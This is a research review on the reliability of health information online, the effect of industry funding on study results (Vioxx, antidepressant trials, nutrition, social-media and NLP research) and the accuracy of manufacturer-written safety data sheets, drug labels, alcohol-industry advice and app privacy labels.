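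Another weakness of nearly all this research is that assessors have to check who wrote and sponsored each page, so they learn who owns it. Those who distrust companies may then score the rest of the page more harshly. A better test would have people score pages paid for by a treatment's maker and independent pages about the same treatment, without knowing which were which. Research on drug trials comes closer to separating sellers from everyone else, because the sponsor is usually on record.

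Together, these studies don't support a general rule that commercial health information is less accurate. They suggest that pages meant to sell a particular treatment can contain very little information, although only the pancreatitis study included many such pages. For most readers, the more useful question is whether they can spot a bad page.

### Do credibility markers predict accuracy?

Readers look for signs that health information is reliable. *Health misinformation, digital health literacy, and attitudes toward science among university students*, a 2026 survey of 407 students, found that the two most common criteria students said they used were whether the information was up to date (49%) and whether it came from health professionals (45%). In *Health Care and Health Information Access by Parents With Young Children*, parents in Queensland told interviewers that they checked for an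 official web address and the author's qualifications.

Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, checked whether 121 websites about five common health topics, including emergency contraception and sprained ankles, gave their sources, had a date, and graded the strength of their evidence. They measured each site's accuracy as the share of statements in a published guideline that it included. Sites with these features were more accurate, but the correlation was slight or at best moderate.

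Whether a site gives its sources can't help readers much in telling good sites from bad, because 113 of the 121 sites (93%) gave them. Only 28 sites covered more than two-thirds of the guideline, so at least three-quarters of the sites that gave sources fell short of that level.

Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, tested a longer list of markers on 100 pages about treating a child's fever at home. The HONcode logo, a .org address and a copyright notice were associated with accuracy. A named author was not, even one with medical credentials. Pages that were out of date or carried advertising were no less accurate than others. Students now rely most on a recent date and a professional author, and neither was a sign of accuracy in this study.

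The largest of these tests is a 2008 study by Bernstam and colleagues. They ran 15 searches about breast cancer on five search engines, collected 343 pages and checked each one for 15 quality criteria. HealthDay reported that the criteria included authors' credentials, references and editorial review. Two clinicians found 41 false statements on 18 of the pages. No criterion or combination of criteria reliably identified those pages, and the number of criteria a page met explained 1.6% of the variation in whether it had an error.

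The 1.6% figure makes the criteria look slightly worse than they are. When only 5% of pages have errors, even a score that ranked every page with errors below every page without them would explain only about 23% of the variation, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. But 1.6% is still a small part of that. The criteria also had little room to help, because a reader who ignored them and believed every page would have been right about 95% of the pages.

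The subject of a page was a much better guide to its accuracy. The odds of an error were 15.6 times as high on pages that discussed alternative medicine as on other pages. For example, if 3% of the other pages had an error, about a third of the alternative-medicine pages would have one, which is about 11 times the rate. Readers can see a page's subject without checking credentials. Many alternative remedies are sold commercially, but Bernstam and colleagues measured the topic, not the commercial interest.

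The HONcode seal has a mixed record. In the diabetes study by Ng and colleagues, eight of the ten websites with the highest DISCERN scores had the seal, and none of the next 16 did. But both the seal and DISCERN reward a site for giving its sources and dates, so they would tend to agree even if neither was related to accuracy. Ling and colleagues compared the seal with the content of pages about statins. The eight sites with the seal averaged 16 out of 40 for accuracy and the other 12 averaged 13.25, a modest difference that was not statistically significant with so few sites. Their broader list of 13 credibility items was no better a guide to accuracy, with a correlation of only about 0.2 in the published scores.

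A lack of markers doesn't reliably identify a seller, either. The Chinese clinics had more markers than anyone else, but in *Searching for Social Media Addiction*, a 2021 study of 23 websites, the treatment and therapy group had the fewest. Five of the six sites in that group named no author, editor or reviewer.

In one study, simple labels were a good guide to a website's quality. *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2005) scored 24 websites about depression, as they stood in April 2003, against 20 statements from a clinical guideline. Sites with a disclaimer averaged 7.0, compared with 1.2 for those without one. The gap was almost as large for privacy policies (6.4 compared with 1.9), even though they have nothing to do with depression. Sites that promoted a product or service scored no worse than the others.

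The likely explanation is that more than half of the sites belonged to individuals, whose sites averaged 1.5, while those of organisations averaged 6.1. In 2003, a privacy policy was probably a sign that an organisation ran the site. It can't be much of a sign now, since all 20 of the statin websites had one. Copyright notices, which were a sign of accuracy in Fallis and Frické's 2002 study, appeared on 20 of the 23 websites about social media addiction. Both are easy to add, so careless publishers add them too once readers and search engines start to look for them.

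### Judging the content

Griffiths and Christensen also tested DISCERN, and their result is the best evidence that readers can recognise good health information. Two health professionals and three people who had experienced depression but had no training in mental health used it to score the 24 depression websites. The professionals' scores correlated with the guideline scores at 0.80, and the untrained group's at 0.62. The professionals' scores therefore explained 64% (0.80 squared) of the variation in the guideline scores, and the untrained group's explained 38%.

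Most of DISCERN's questions require the reader to think about the text. The question about whether a page makes clear when its information was produced requires little more than looking for a date, and it had the weakest correlation with the guideline score (0.37 for the professionals and 0.18 for the untrained group). The strongest correlations (0.88 and 0.68) were for a question about relevance, which asks whether the page answers what readers would want to know and whether its recommendations are realistic. These were slightly higher than the correlations for the whole instrument. Some of that may be luck, since this was the best of 15 questions tested on only 24 websites, but it ranked first in both groups.

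The untrained group's general impressions also matched the guideline scores. Each member said whether the people behind a site seemed to know about depression. Depending on the member, average scores were between 4.6 and 5.8 for sites that got a yes and between 0.6 and 1.8 for sites that got a no. Scores did not clearly differ between sites they found attractive and sites they didn't.

These results contradict the breast cancer study less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Bernstam and colleagues looked for false statements, which were rare. Griffiths and Christensen counted how many guideline statements a site got right, and the average was only 3.6 out of 20. A site that explains treatments in detail will tend to score well on both that count and DISCERN. So the correlation shows that careful readers can pick out thorough websites, but not that they can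 spot false claims.

The three people were also not typical readers. They had personal experience of depression, and the researchers employed them to do the scoring and gave them the DISCERN handbook. Someone worried about a symptom won't work through 16 questions for every search result. However, a few of the questions are easy to remember and well suited to a seller's page, particularly whether it describes the treatment's risks, what would happen without treatment, and what the other options are. The websites about high blood pressure did badly on the question about risks, which anyone can notice without medical knowledge. Few people seem to check, though. Only 20% of the students in the 2026 survey said they considered whether a page reported only positive effects or concealed risks, and 14.5% considered whether it was open about its purpose.

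These questions help only with omissions that a reader can notice. A patient can notice that a page about statins never mentions side effects, but is very unlikely to notice that it leaves out the recommended dose for preventing a first heart attack, because they would have to know the recommendation already. A page that lists four side effects and omits a fifth looks complete, and an untrained reader using the handbook would probably give it full marks.

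False claims are harder still to spot, even for capable readers who are looking for them. Kortum, Edwards and Richards-Kortum (2008), in *The Impact of Inaccurate Internet Health Information*, asked 34 students at a specialist science high school in Houston to search Google for "vaccine safety" and "vaccine danger" and judge the accuracy of what they found. Most finished the exercise with inaccurate beliefs about vaccines.

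## How much does company funding change what studies report?

Studies that a company pays for tend to favour its product more often than other studies do. This is called the funding effect. In drug research the effect is moderate on average, and much of it seems to come from which results reach the public.

### Seventy-five papers on drugs and devices

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Each interval in the table is the range of values that fits the data reasonably well.

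| What the papers compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour it | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour it | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour it | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

At a risk ratio of 1.27, if 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The last row covers spin, or whether a study's conclusions match its data. If they matched in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

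The row of the table that matters most for safety, reported harms, has the least evidence. Lundh and colleagues found no difference there, but they had data from only four papers. The interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results in company-funded studies to almost three times as many, so there could still be a large bias.

Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, calling it "definitive evidence" of bias. That claim is stronger than the review's own grades for its evidence, which were moderate for results and low for conclusions.

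Other figures in this literature look larger, partly because they are odds ratios. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin and colleagues, 2003) found that the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were 4.05 times as high in sponsored studies. If 70% of the other studies were favourable, about 90% of the sponsored ones would be, a risk ratio of only 1.29. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) found favourable results in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9 but a risk ratio of 1.15.

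Poor research methods don't explain the gap. Reviewers routinely check whether a trial assigned treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, and whether patients and doctors were kept from knowing who got which treatment (blinding). They also check how many patients the trial lost track of and whether the report leaves out outcomes. Sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding and about the same on everything else. A doctor who ignored every trial that failed these checks would therefore still get too favorable a picture.

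The checks miss the problem because they assess each trial separately and rely on its authors' description. A trial can pass them all even if the company ran four others and published none of them. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) point out in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* that outcomes missing from a published article are also hard to detect.

### Convenient questions and weak rivals

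A company can influence a study's results by choosing which question the study is designed to answer. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. The main question in a trial called VIGOR was whether Vioxx caused fewer stomach and gut problems than naproxen, another painkiller. *Expression of Concern*, a 2005 notice by Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explains that the researchers also monitored heart problems but did not design the trial around them.

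Merck ran another trial on the same question after the drug was on the market. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) quotes Merck's chief scientist, who counted the trial among the company's "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". The question was reasonable, because stomach problems matter to patients, but a company that keeps asking it will build up many favourable papers on a drug whose main danger is to the heart.

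A drug also looks better when it is compared with a weaker one. Oostrom studied trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and found that companies tended to test their own drugs against less effective ones. Giving too low a dose of the comparison drug can have the same effect. In 1996, independent researchers concluded from earlier trials that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective against major depression. The Pfizer-backed researchers complained that earlier studies had used "inadequate doses" of the comparison antidepressant. Critics replied that the new trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's strongest advocates did not expect it to help. Both complaints could be right, and a standard quality check would not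 detect either problem.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

Outside researchers usually can't see unpublished trials, but antidepressant trials are an exception. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, good or bad. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the trials published in journals.

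| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA had counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The drugs beat placebo in the complete data, but they looked 32% more effective in the journals.

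Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that the companies held them back. Journals often published trials with weak results, but the link between a drug's success and publication was much stronger when the drug's maker had sponsored the trial.

In an update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 of the positive trials. Of the other 15, they published seven with the disappointing result made clear and two as successes, and never published the remaining six. The researchers found that journals had accurately reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials of these newer drugs, up from 11% for older ones. Rules on registering trials in advance probably contributed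 to the improvement.

The improvement was uneven. The companies behind the two newest drugs published every trial accurately. Five of vilazodone's seven trials failed, and only the two successful ones appeared in journals.

The two failed trials that appeared as a success tested desvenlafaxine, and the result changed because the journal article used a different analysis. Many patients leave a trial early, so researchers need a rule for scoring them. The main analysis in the FDA's files used each patient's last recorded score, and by that rule both trials failed. The journal article pooled the two trials and used a statistical model to allow for the missing scores. The combined result was statistically significant, and the article's summary highlighted it. The fact that neither trial had succeeded alone did not appear until the fifth page of the results.

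Pooling the two trials would not have shown a clear benefit by itself. Turner and colleagues combined them using the FDA's figures and got an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28, which includes zero. The article's statistical model is respectable, and a reader would have had little reason to object to it, but it wasn't the method the company had planned to rely on. Other companies have switched the outcome itself, for instance by giving most space to a secondary measure that happened to improve.

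### Deaths and heart attacks in the Vioxx trials

Turner and colleagues studied whether drugs work, not whether they are safe. Lawsuits over Vioxx brought out documents about harms.

The VIGOR article reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, but there had been 20. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported that at least two of the article's authors had known about the other three for four and a half months before publication. Merck replied that these three had happened after the trial's agreed cut-off date. Including them raises the relative risk of heart attack from 4.25 to 5.0. The omission was serious, but the published figure already gave readers good reason to worry about the drug.

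Merck also tested Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder problems with memory and thinking. Articles on two of these trials, published in 2004 and 2005, concluded that the drug was "well tolerated" but included no analysis of deaths, HealthDay reported. Merck had done such analyses, but Psaty and Kronmal found that it neither gave them to the FDA nor published them promptly.

In July 2001 Merck sent the FDA a count of only the deaths that occurred during treatment, so it might have left out patients who felt ill, stopped taking the drug and died later. Even so, the count included 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on Vioxx (2.7%), compared with 17 among 1,075 on placebo (1.6%). On those figures alone the difference could just about be due to chance, but an article about how well patients tolerated the drug should surely have mentioned it. Merck disputed this account and said it had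 later given the FDA revised figures, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*.

The article on another Vioxx trial, ADVANTAGE, had a professor as its first author but still left out some of the patients who had died. The professor, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft of the article. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes him as saying, "Basically, I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me."

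### Do companies simply test better drugs?

A late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average, so a company will prefer to test drugs it expects to work. If company-funded trials succeed more often for that reason, their higher success rate is not evidence of bias.

Oostrom tested this by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs with different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. In placebo comparisons sponsored by the maker of paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31% of those on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of two points.

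In Oostrom's analysis of 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it was compared with the same alternative without the maker's involvement. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, while the average advantage of a drug over its comparison was 0.35. Oostrom defined involvement broadly, counting even an author's declared tie to the company, but excluding such ties made little difference.

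The objection was partly right, because companies do choose to fund more effective drugs and to test them against weaker ones. But neither choice can explain Oostrom's 49%, because she compared trials of the same two drugs. The effect was 39% when she compared company trials with government and university trials. It rose to 83% when she compared company trials only with one another, where a rival company had often funded the other trial. One would expect this increase if financial interest were the cause.

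Sponsored trials tended to come earlier in a drug's life, when results might be unusually good. Allowing for this reduced the effect from 0.17 to 0.14. Differences in dose, trial length and type of patient explained very little, although Oostrom could not measure everything that might matter, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

Unpublished trials explained much more. When Oostrom added estimates of the missing results, between half and nine-tenths of the effect disappeared. These calculations are imprecise because they assume that the missing trials resemble the 77 unpublished ones she could find, but they fit what Turner and colleagues found in the FDA's files.

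Another common defence is that company trials are rigorous, and the evidence supports it. In the 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues, none of the 13 studies that had examined methods found company-funded research to be of poorer quality. This is a good reason to believe the measurements in a company's published trial, but it doesn't help readers judge the trials that the company did not publish.

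### Soft drinks, milk and tobacco

A much larger number comes from research on food. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles about the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. The people who judged whether each conclusion was favourable did not know who had paid for the work, a safeguard that most research on health websites lacks. The odds of a favourable rather than unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high when industry had paid for all of the work as when it had paid for none.

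Lesser and colleagues described their results as showing that industry-funded articles were "four to eight times more likely" to favour the sponsor, and other writers have repeated the sevenfold figure. This treats an odds ratio as a risk ratio. If half of the independent articles with a clear verdict were favourable, an odds ratio of 7.61 would mean that 88% of the industry-funded ones were, which is 1.8 times as many. The interval around 7.61 is also enormous, from 1.27 to 45.73. The most striking result came from experiments in which people consumed the drinks or their ingredients. None of the 16 with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, but seven of the other 19 did, as Katan (2007) notes in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*

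Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, later combined eight reports covering 340 studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. The interval, from 0.99 to 1.72, just includes no difference, so Chartres and colleagues called the evidence suggestive. Their estimate is almost the same as the 1.34 for drugs and devices, but is based on less data. The earlier sevenfold figure was not sevenfold in the ordinary sense, so the lower estimate does not mean that the effect had shrunk to nothing.

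Independent researchers have biases too, such as loyalty to a favourite theory. Lesser and colleagues argue that these biases tend to cancel out, because some scientists build careers on refuting theories that others defend, while a sponsor's interest always favours the same conclusions. The argument is plausible for a whole field, though it may fail where most independent researchers share a view.

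Scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Tobacco companies also promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, and Coca-Cola has funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so studies like these can be accurate, but they help the sponsor by drawing attention to causes other than its own product.

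### Company ties in technology research

Research on technology companies has so far shown much more about who has ties to industry than about how those ties affect results.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. In 27.65% of them, at least one author worked for a company. The share peaked at 36% in 2022 and remained above one third in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, even if it had no influence, and they did not compare the papers' findings. These affiliations are easy to see because they are printed under the authors' names.

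Many company ties in social media research are harder to see. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Readers could have learned of a tie from the article itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules required authors to disclose.

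The researchers also estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. That estimate is much less reliable, because they treat the 82 reviewers who gave their names as representative of all the anonymous ones, and they count even a recent joint paper with a company's employee as a tie.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves behave, which is more likely to reveal harm from a platform's design. The pattern resembles Coca-Cola's interest in exercise. But the researchers can't tell whether companies changed anyone's choice of topic or supported people already working on topics that suited the companies. They also did not test whether scientists with company ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies,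 so the study isn't evidence that funding affects results.

Undisclosed business ties also occur in writing about AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article whose 17 authors wanted strong evidence of risk before governments commit to far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had business affiliations that the article didn't list. An October 2024 update disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the affiliations. The five may well have held the same opinion without these ties.

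The closest thing to evidence that funding changes results is a comparison of Meta's statistical standards in a 2025 article by Bak-Coleman and colleagues. When Meta's researchers studied whether Facebook improves well-being, they used a lenient threshold, counting a result as significant if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) was below 0.1. In later work with academics on the 2020 US election, where the effects might be harmful, the researchers used a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. They reported no significant effect, although 0.076 would have counted as significant in the well-being study.

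Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and teams often differ in their habits. A few examples picked by critics can't show how often a company's standards shift in its favour. Measuring that would require a large set of company and independent studies of the same question, like the trials Oostrom compared for each pair of drugs.

Missing studies are an even bigger obstacle. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company changed its platform and banned several important accounts. Hate speech was falling on other platforms at the time, so the measures may have had little to do with the decline. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no study in which Facebook reported that such a measure had failed, and they suspect the company had tried other measures first. Turner and colleagues could check a similar suspicion about antidepressants because the FDA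 had a record of every trial, but no outsider has a record of every experiment Facebook has run.

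## How reliable are the safety warnings that manufacturers write?

Drinks companies, chemical suppliers, drug makers and app developers describe the dangers of their own products, much as AI developers do in system cards. Researchers have compared many of these companies' descriptions with outside evidence, and most of the errors they found make the product look safer than it is. This could be because companies want to reassure buyers, but carelessness can have the same effect, since leaving out a hazard by mistake also makes a product look safer.

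### Drinks companies on cancer

Large drinks companies fund organisations that advise the public on "responsible drinking", such as Drinkaware in Britain and DrinkWise in Australia. No regulator approves their health pages. *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer* (Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues, 2018) compared the pages of 21 such organisations and five drinks producers with expert reviews. The International Agency for Research on Cancer linked alcohol to cancers of the mouth, throat, oesophagus and liver in 1988, and added breast and bowel cancer in 2007. By 2016, when the researchers collected the pages, reviews had also concluded that the risk of breast cancer and several other cancers starts to rise at low levels of drinking.

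The researchers judged that 24 of the 26 had significant omissions or misrepresented the evidence. Eighteen didn't mention cancer or left out particular cancers. For example, a website run by Diageo listed cirrhosis, brain damage and death among the effects of alcohol, but not cancer. Some statements were false. Éduc'alcool, in Quebec, wrote that "no causal relationship has been shown between moderate drinking and breast cancer". Citing research didn't guarantee accuracy either. The International Alliance for Responsible Drinking cited 48 peer-reviewed publications on alcohol and cancer, more than any of the others, but still wrote that alcohol-related cancers "have been linked with heavy drinking".

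These results depend on judgement. Two researchers independently sorted quotations from the pages by the tactic they seemed to use, and their agreement was only 0.4 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If chance alone would make them agree on half the quotations, a kappa of 0.4 means that they agreed on 70%. The sorting is therefore not very reliable, but noticing that a page on the harms of alcohol never mentions cancer takes less judgement. A bigger weakness is that the study did not compare these pages with independent ones. Charities and governments might leave out bowel cancer too, just as nearly all the statin websites left out the recommended dose, whoever owned them.

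Drinkaware's advisers also disputed one of Petticrew and colleagues' examples, a paragraph about age, family history and other causes of breast cancer. Petticrew and colleagues had complained that such messages did not acknowledge alcohol's independent effect. But Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware’s website*, correctly pointed out that earlier paragraphs on the same page explained that alcohol raises the risk, by 7–12% for every 10 grams a day.

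Petticrew's group answered that it had found other misleading cancer information from Drinkaware, according to *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*. *The Perils of Partnership* reports that the head of Public Health England, a government agency, also pressed the charity over its wording on cancer shortly before their joint campaign, writing, "We believe the evidence says cause". The two organisations agreed to commission a review of the website.

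### Pregnancy advice from industry and government

In *Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption*, Lim, Van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2019) compared 23 industry-funded websites with 19 government health websites, a comparison the cancer study lacked. To be fair to the industry, they left out charities devoted to fetal alcohol syndrome, a set of birth defects caused by drinking in pregnancy, because those charities would naturally give more detail.

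| What the website contained | Industry-funded (23) | Government (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Any information on the risks of drinking while pregnant | 21 | 19 |
| Information on fetal alcohol syndrome | 10 | 17 |
| A warning about early pregnancy | 2 | 11 |
| A statement that no amount of alcohol is safe in pregnancy | 16 | 18 |
| Wording that stressed scientific uncertainty | 7 | 0 |
| Other causes suggested for the same harms | 4 | 0 |

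Neglect could explain the first four rows, since some of the industry-funded sites belonged to individual drinks brands, which may have put little effort into health advice. But neglect should lead to fewer statements of every kind, and the industry-funded sites had more of the two kinds in the last rows, both of which tend to reassure. For instance, some suggested that a mother's diet, genes or poverty influence the harm.

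The difference in wording about uncertainty is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009), though the difference in other causes could be (p = 0.08). Lim and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which reach significance more easily because they test for a difference in only one direction. With the usual two-tailed test, the p-value for the difference in statements that no amount is safe would be just above 0.05. The gaps on fetal alcohol syndrome and early pregnancy are too large for the choice of test to matter.

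Much of the uncertainty about light drinking during pregnancy is real. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm is limited below 32 grams of alcohol a week, or four British units. Health agencies therefore advise pregnant women not to drink at all. Diageo's site told readers that research "has yet to establish a 'safe' amount to drink during pregnancy". This is accurate, but it suggests that a safe amount exists and scientists just haven't found it yet.

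Criticism and press coverage did not solve the problem. Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Do alcohol industry-funded organisations act to correct misinformation?*, went back to seven of the organisations' websites in 2022. They found no pregnancy advice for consumers on two. Of the other five, only one used language that stressed uncertainty, but three suggested other causes for the harms. A search for "pregnancy" on Drinkaware's British site brought up a rebuttal of press coverage of the 2019 study before any advice.

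Three of the five researchers had also worked on the 2019 study, and the team defines misinformation very broadly. They object to a Drinkaware passage because the advice not to drink comes at the end, even though the passage opens with a warning that drinking at any stage of pregnancy can harm the baby. They also count badly designed search tools as misinformation. On one American site, a search for FASD, the disorders that alcohol causes in unborn children, found pages with the words "fast" and "faster", which was surely due to poor software rather than a strategy.

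Readers may not realise that these organisations have a commercial interest. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that Australians believe the government funds these organisations. Commercial interests were already hard to see on the early web. In 2002 Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, assessed 460 websites about health, finance and shopping. *Credibility on the web* (Scribbins, 2002) reported that 60% of the sites had no information that would help a reader judge whether commercial interests influenced the content, and that 26% did not make clear who owned them. Two American price-comparison sites disclosed that shops could pay for a higher position, but only in a section for the shops. The survey did not test whether the information was accurate, and it excluded companies that sold only their own products, so it can't show how undisclosed interests affected what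 people read.

### Chemical safety data sheets

A supplier that sells a hazardous chemical to a business usually has to provide a safety data sheet, which describes the hazards, safe handling and protective equipment. The supplier is responsible for the text, and no regulator approves it first. BlueGreen Alliance's *Obstructing the Right to Know* explains that American rules require the sheet to reflect the scientific evidence accurately and that suppliers have three months to add significant new information.

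This duty has not made the sheets reliable. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008) reviewed 24 studies spanning more than 15 years. Most of the studies found sheets that did not list every chemical in the product, and the missing chemicals included known carcinogens and substances that cause serious allergies. Many workers also found the sheets hard to understand.

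In 2023 inspectors from 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets. Officials on a European Chemicals Agency podcast reported that 35% broke the rules in some way and 27% had incorrect or implausible information. One official's warning that a third of workers might therefore be unable to use the chemicals safely overstates the danger, because the 35% counts every sheet with at least one fault, including faults like a missing product code. If each of a sheet's 16 sections had an independent 2.7% chance of a fault, about 35% of sheets would have at least one. But some of the faults were serious. The most common problem in the section on hazards was an incorrect or incomplete classification of the danger.

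BlueGreen Alliance, an American coalition of unions and environmental groups, reviewed more than 650 safety data sheets and found inaccurate hazard warnings in 30% of them. The group deliberately included well-studied substances such as benzene and formaldehyde, according to its methods page, *The Study*. Chemical Processing's *Safety Data Sheets Come Up Short* (2023) reports that 512 of the sheets were for carcinogens, and 15% of those did not mention cancer risk in the section on hazards. One sheet for vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen, warned only of irritation to the skin, eyes and lungs.

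These numbers don't establish the alliance's conclusion that the chemical industry "hides" potential harms. Anyone can look up that vinyl chloride causes cancer, and 85% of the sheets for carcinogens did include the warning. The alliance also has an interest of its own, because it is developing software to find errors in data sheets.

Other evidence points more towards neglect. Nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles, can have different hazards from the same substance in bulk, but *NanoSafe III* notes that suppliers often reuse the bulk substance's safety data sheet unchanged. It describes a study of 67 sheets in which 36% were unreliable about the nanomaterial and another 36% were only partly reliable. In *Inconsistent health hazard information across safety data sheets*, Lee, Povey and colleagues (2024) found that sheets for the same substances in cleaning products gave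 inconsistent health hazard information. Suppliers of the same substance presumably have similar reasons to play down its dangers, so commercial interest alone wouldn't explain why some include a hazard that others leave out.

Nichols, Scholtz and Horsch (2025) write in *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets* that explosion hazards can be missing from the sheets because of confusion over terms. For example, a powder that doesn't meet the legal definition of an explosive can still explode when it is floating in the air. All three work for Dow, a chemical manufacturer, and might prefer an innocent explanation, but this one is plausible. They also advise readers not to treat a hazard's absence from a sheet as evidence that it doesn't exist.

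### Medicine labels and leaflets

Medicine labels and patient leaflets get much stricter checks. The maker drafts the text, but a regulator such as the FDA compares it with the trial results, including unpublished ones, and must approve it before the drug goes on sale.

But the regulator depends on the company for data, and can't check a label against results it never receives, such as Merck's analyses of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials of Vioxx. Changing a label can also be slow. The trial in which Vioxx patients had more heart attacks appeared in a journal in November 2000, but the American label did not include the result until April 2002. For those 17 months, Merck sold the drug with a more reassuring label than the published evidence justified. We can't tell from one case how often labels are out of date, but this delay clearly favoured Merck.

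Drug makers also have a reason to warn too much. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld damages for a woman who lost an arm after an injection, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. To avoid such lawsuits, a company may list every side effect it can think of, and patients may then overlook the serious ones. It is hard to say how common either error is, because people usually judge other information about a drug against its approved label.

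### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple asks developers to fill in a privacy label for each app in its store, listing the data the app collects and why. Apple publishes rules for the labels, but developers fill them in themselves. Researchers can check the labels by examining an app's code or by running the app and recording what it sends.

*Lalaine* (2022) compared the privacy labels of 5,102 apps with what the apps did. According to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), it found that 67% of the labels didn't match, mostly because developers had not disclosed all the data they collected or all their reasons for collecting it. The 2023 paper also describes a study of 1,687 apps in which only 16% sent data that the developer had not declared. The two figures differ partly because *Lalaine* also counted undisclosed purposes. If a developer declared that an app collects location data but not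 that advertisers use it, the app would fail in *Lalaine* but pass in the smaller study. *Lalaine* also examined the apps' code, while the smaller study relied on the data that apps sent while running.

*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a third study, of 1,759 apps. Of the apps labeled as collecting no data, 80% contained ready-made tracking code. This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the apps used the code to collect data.

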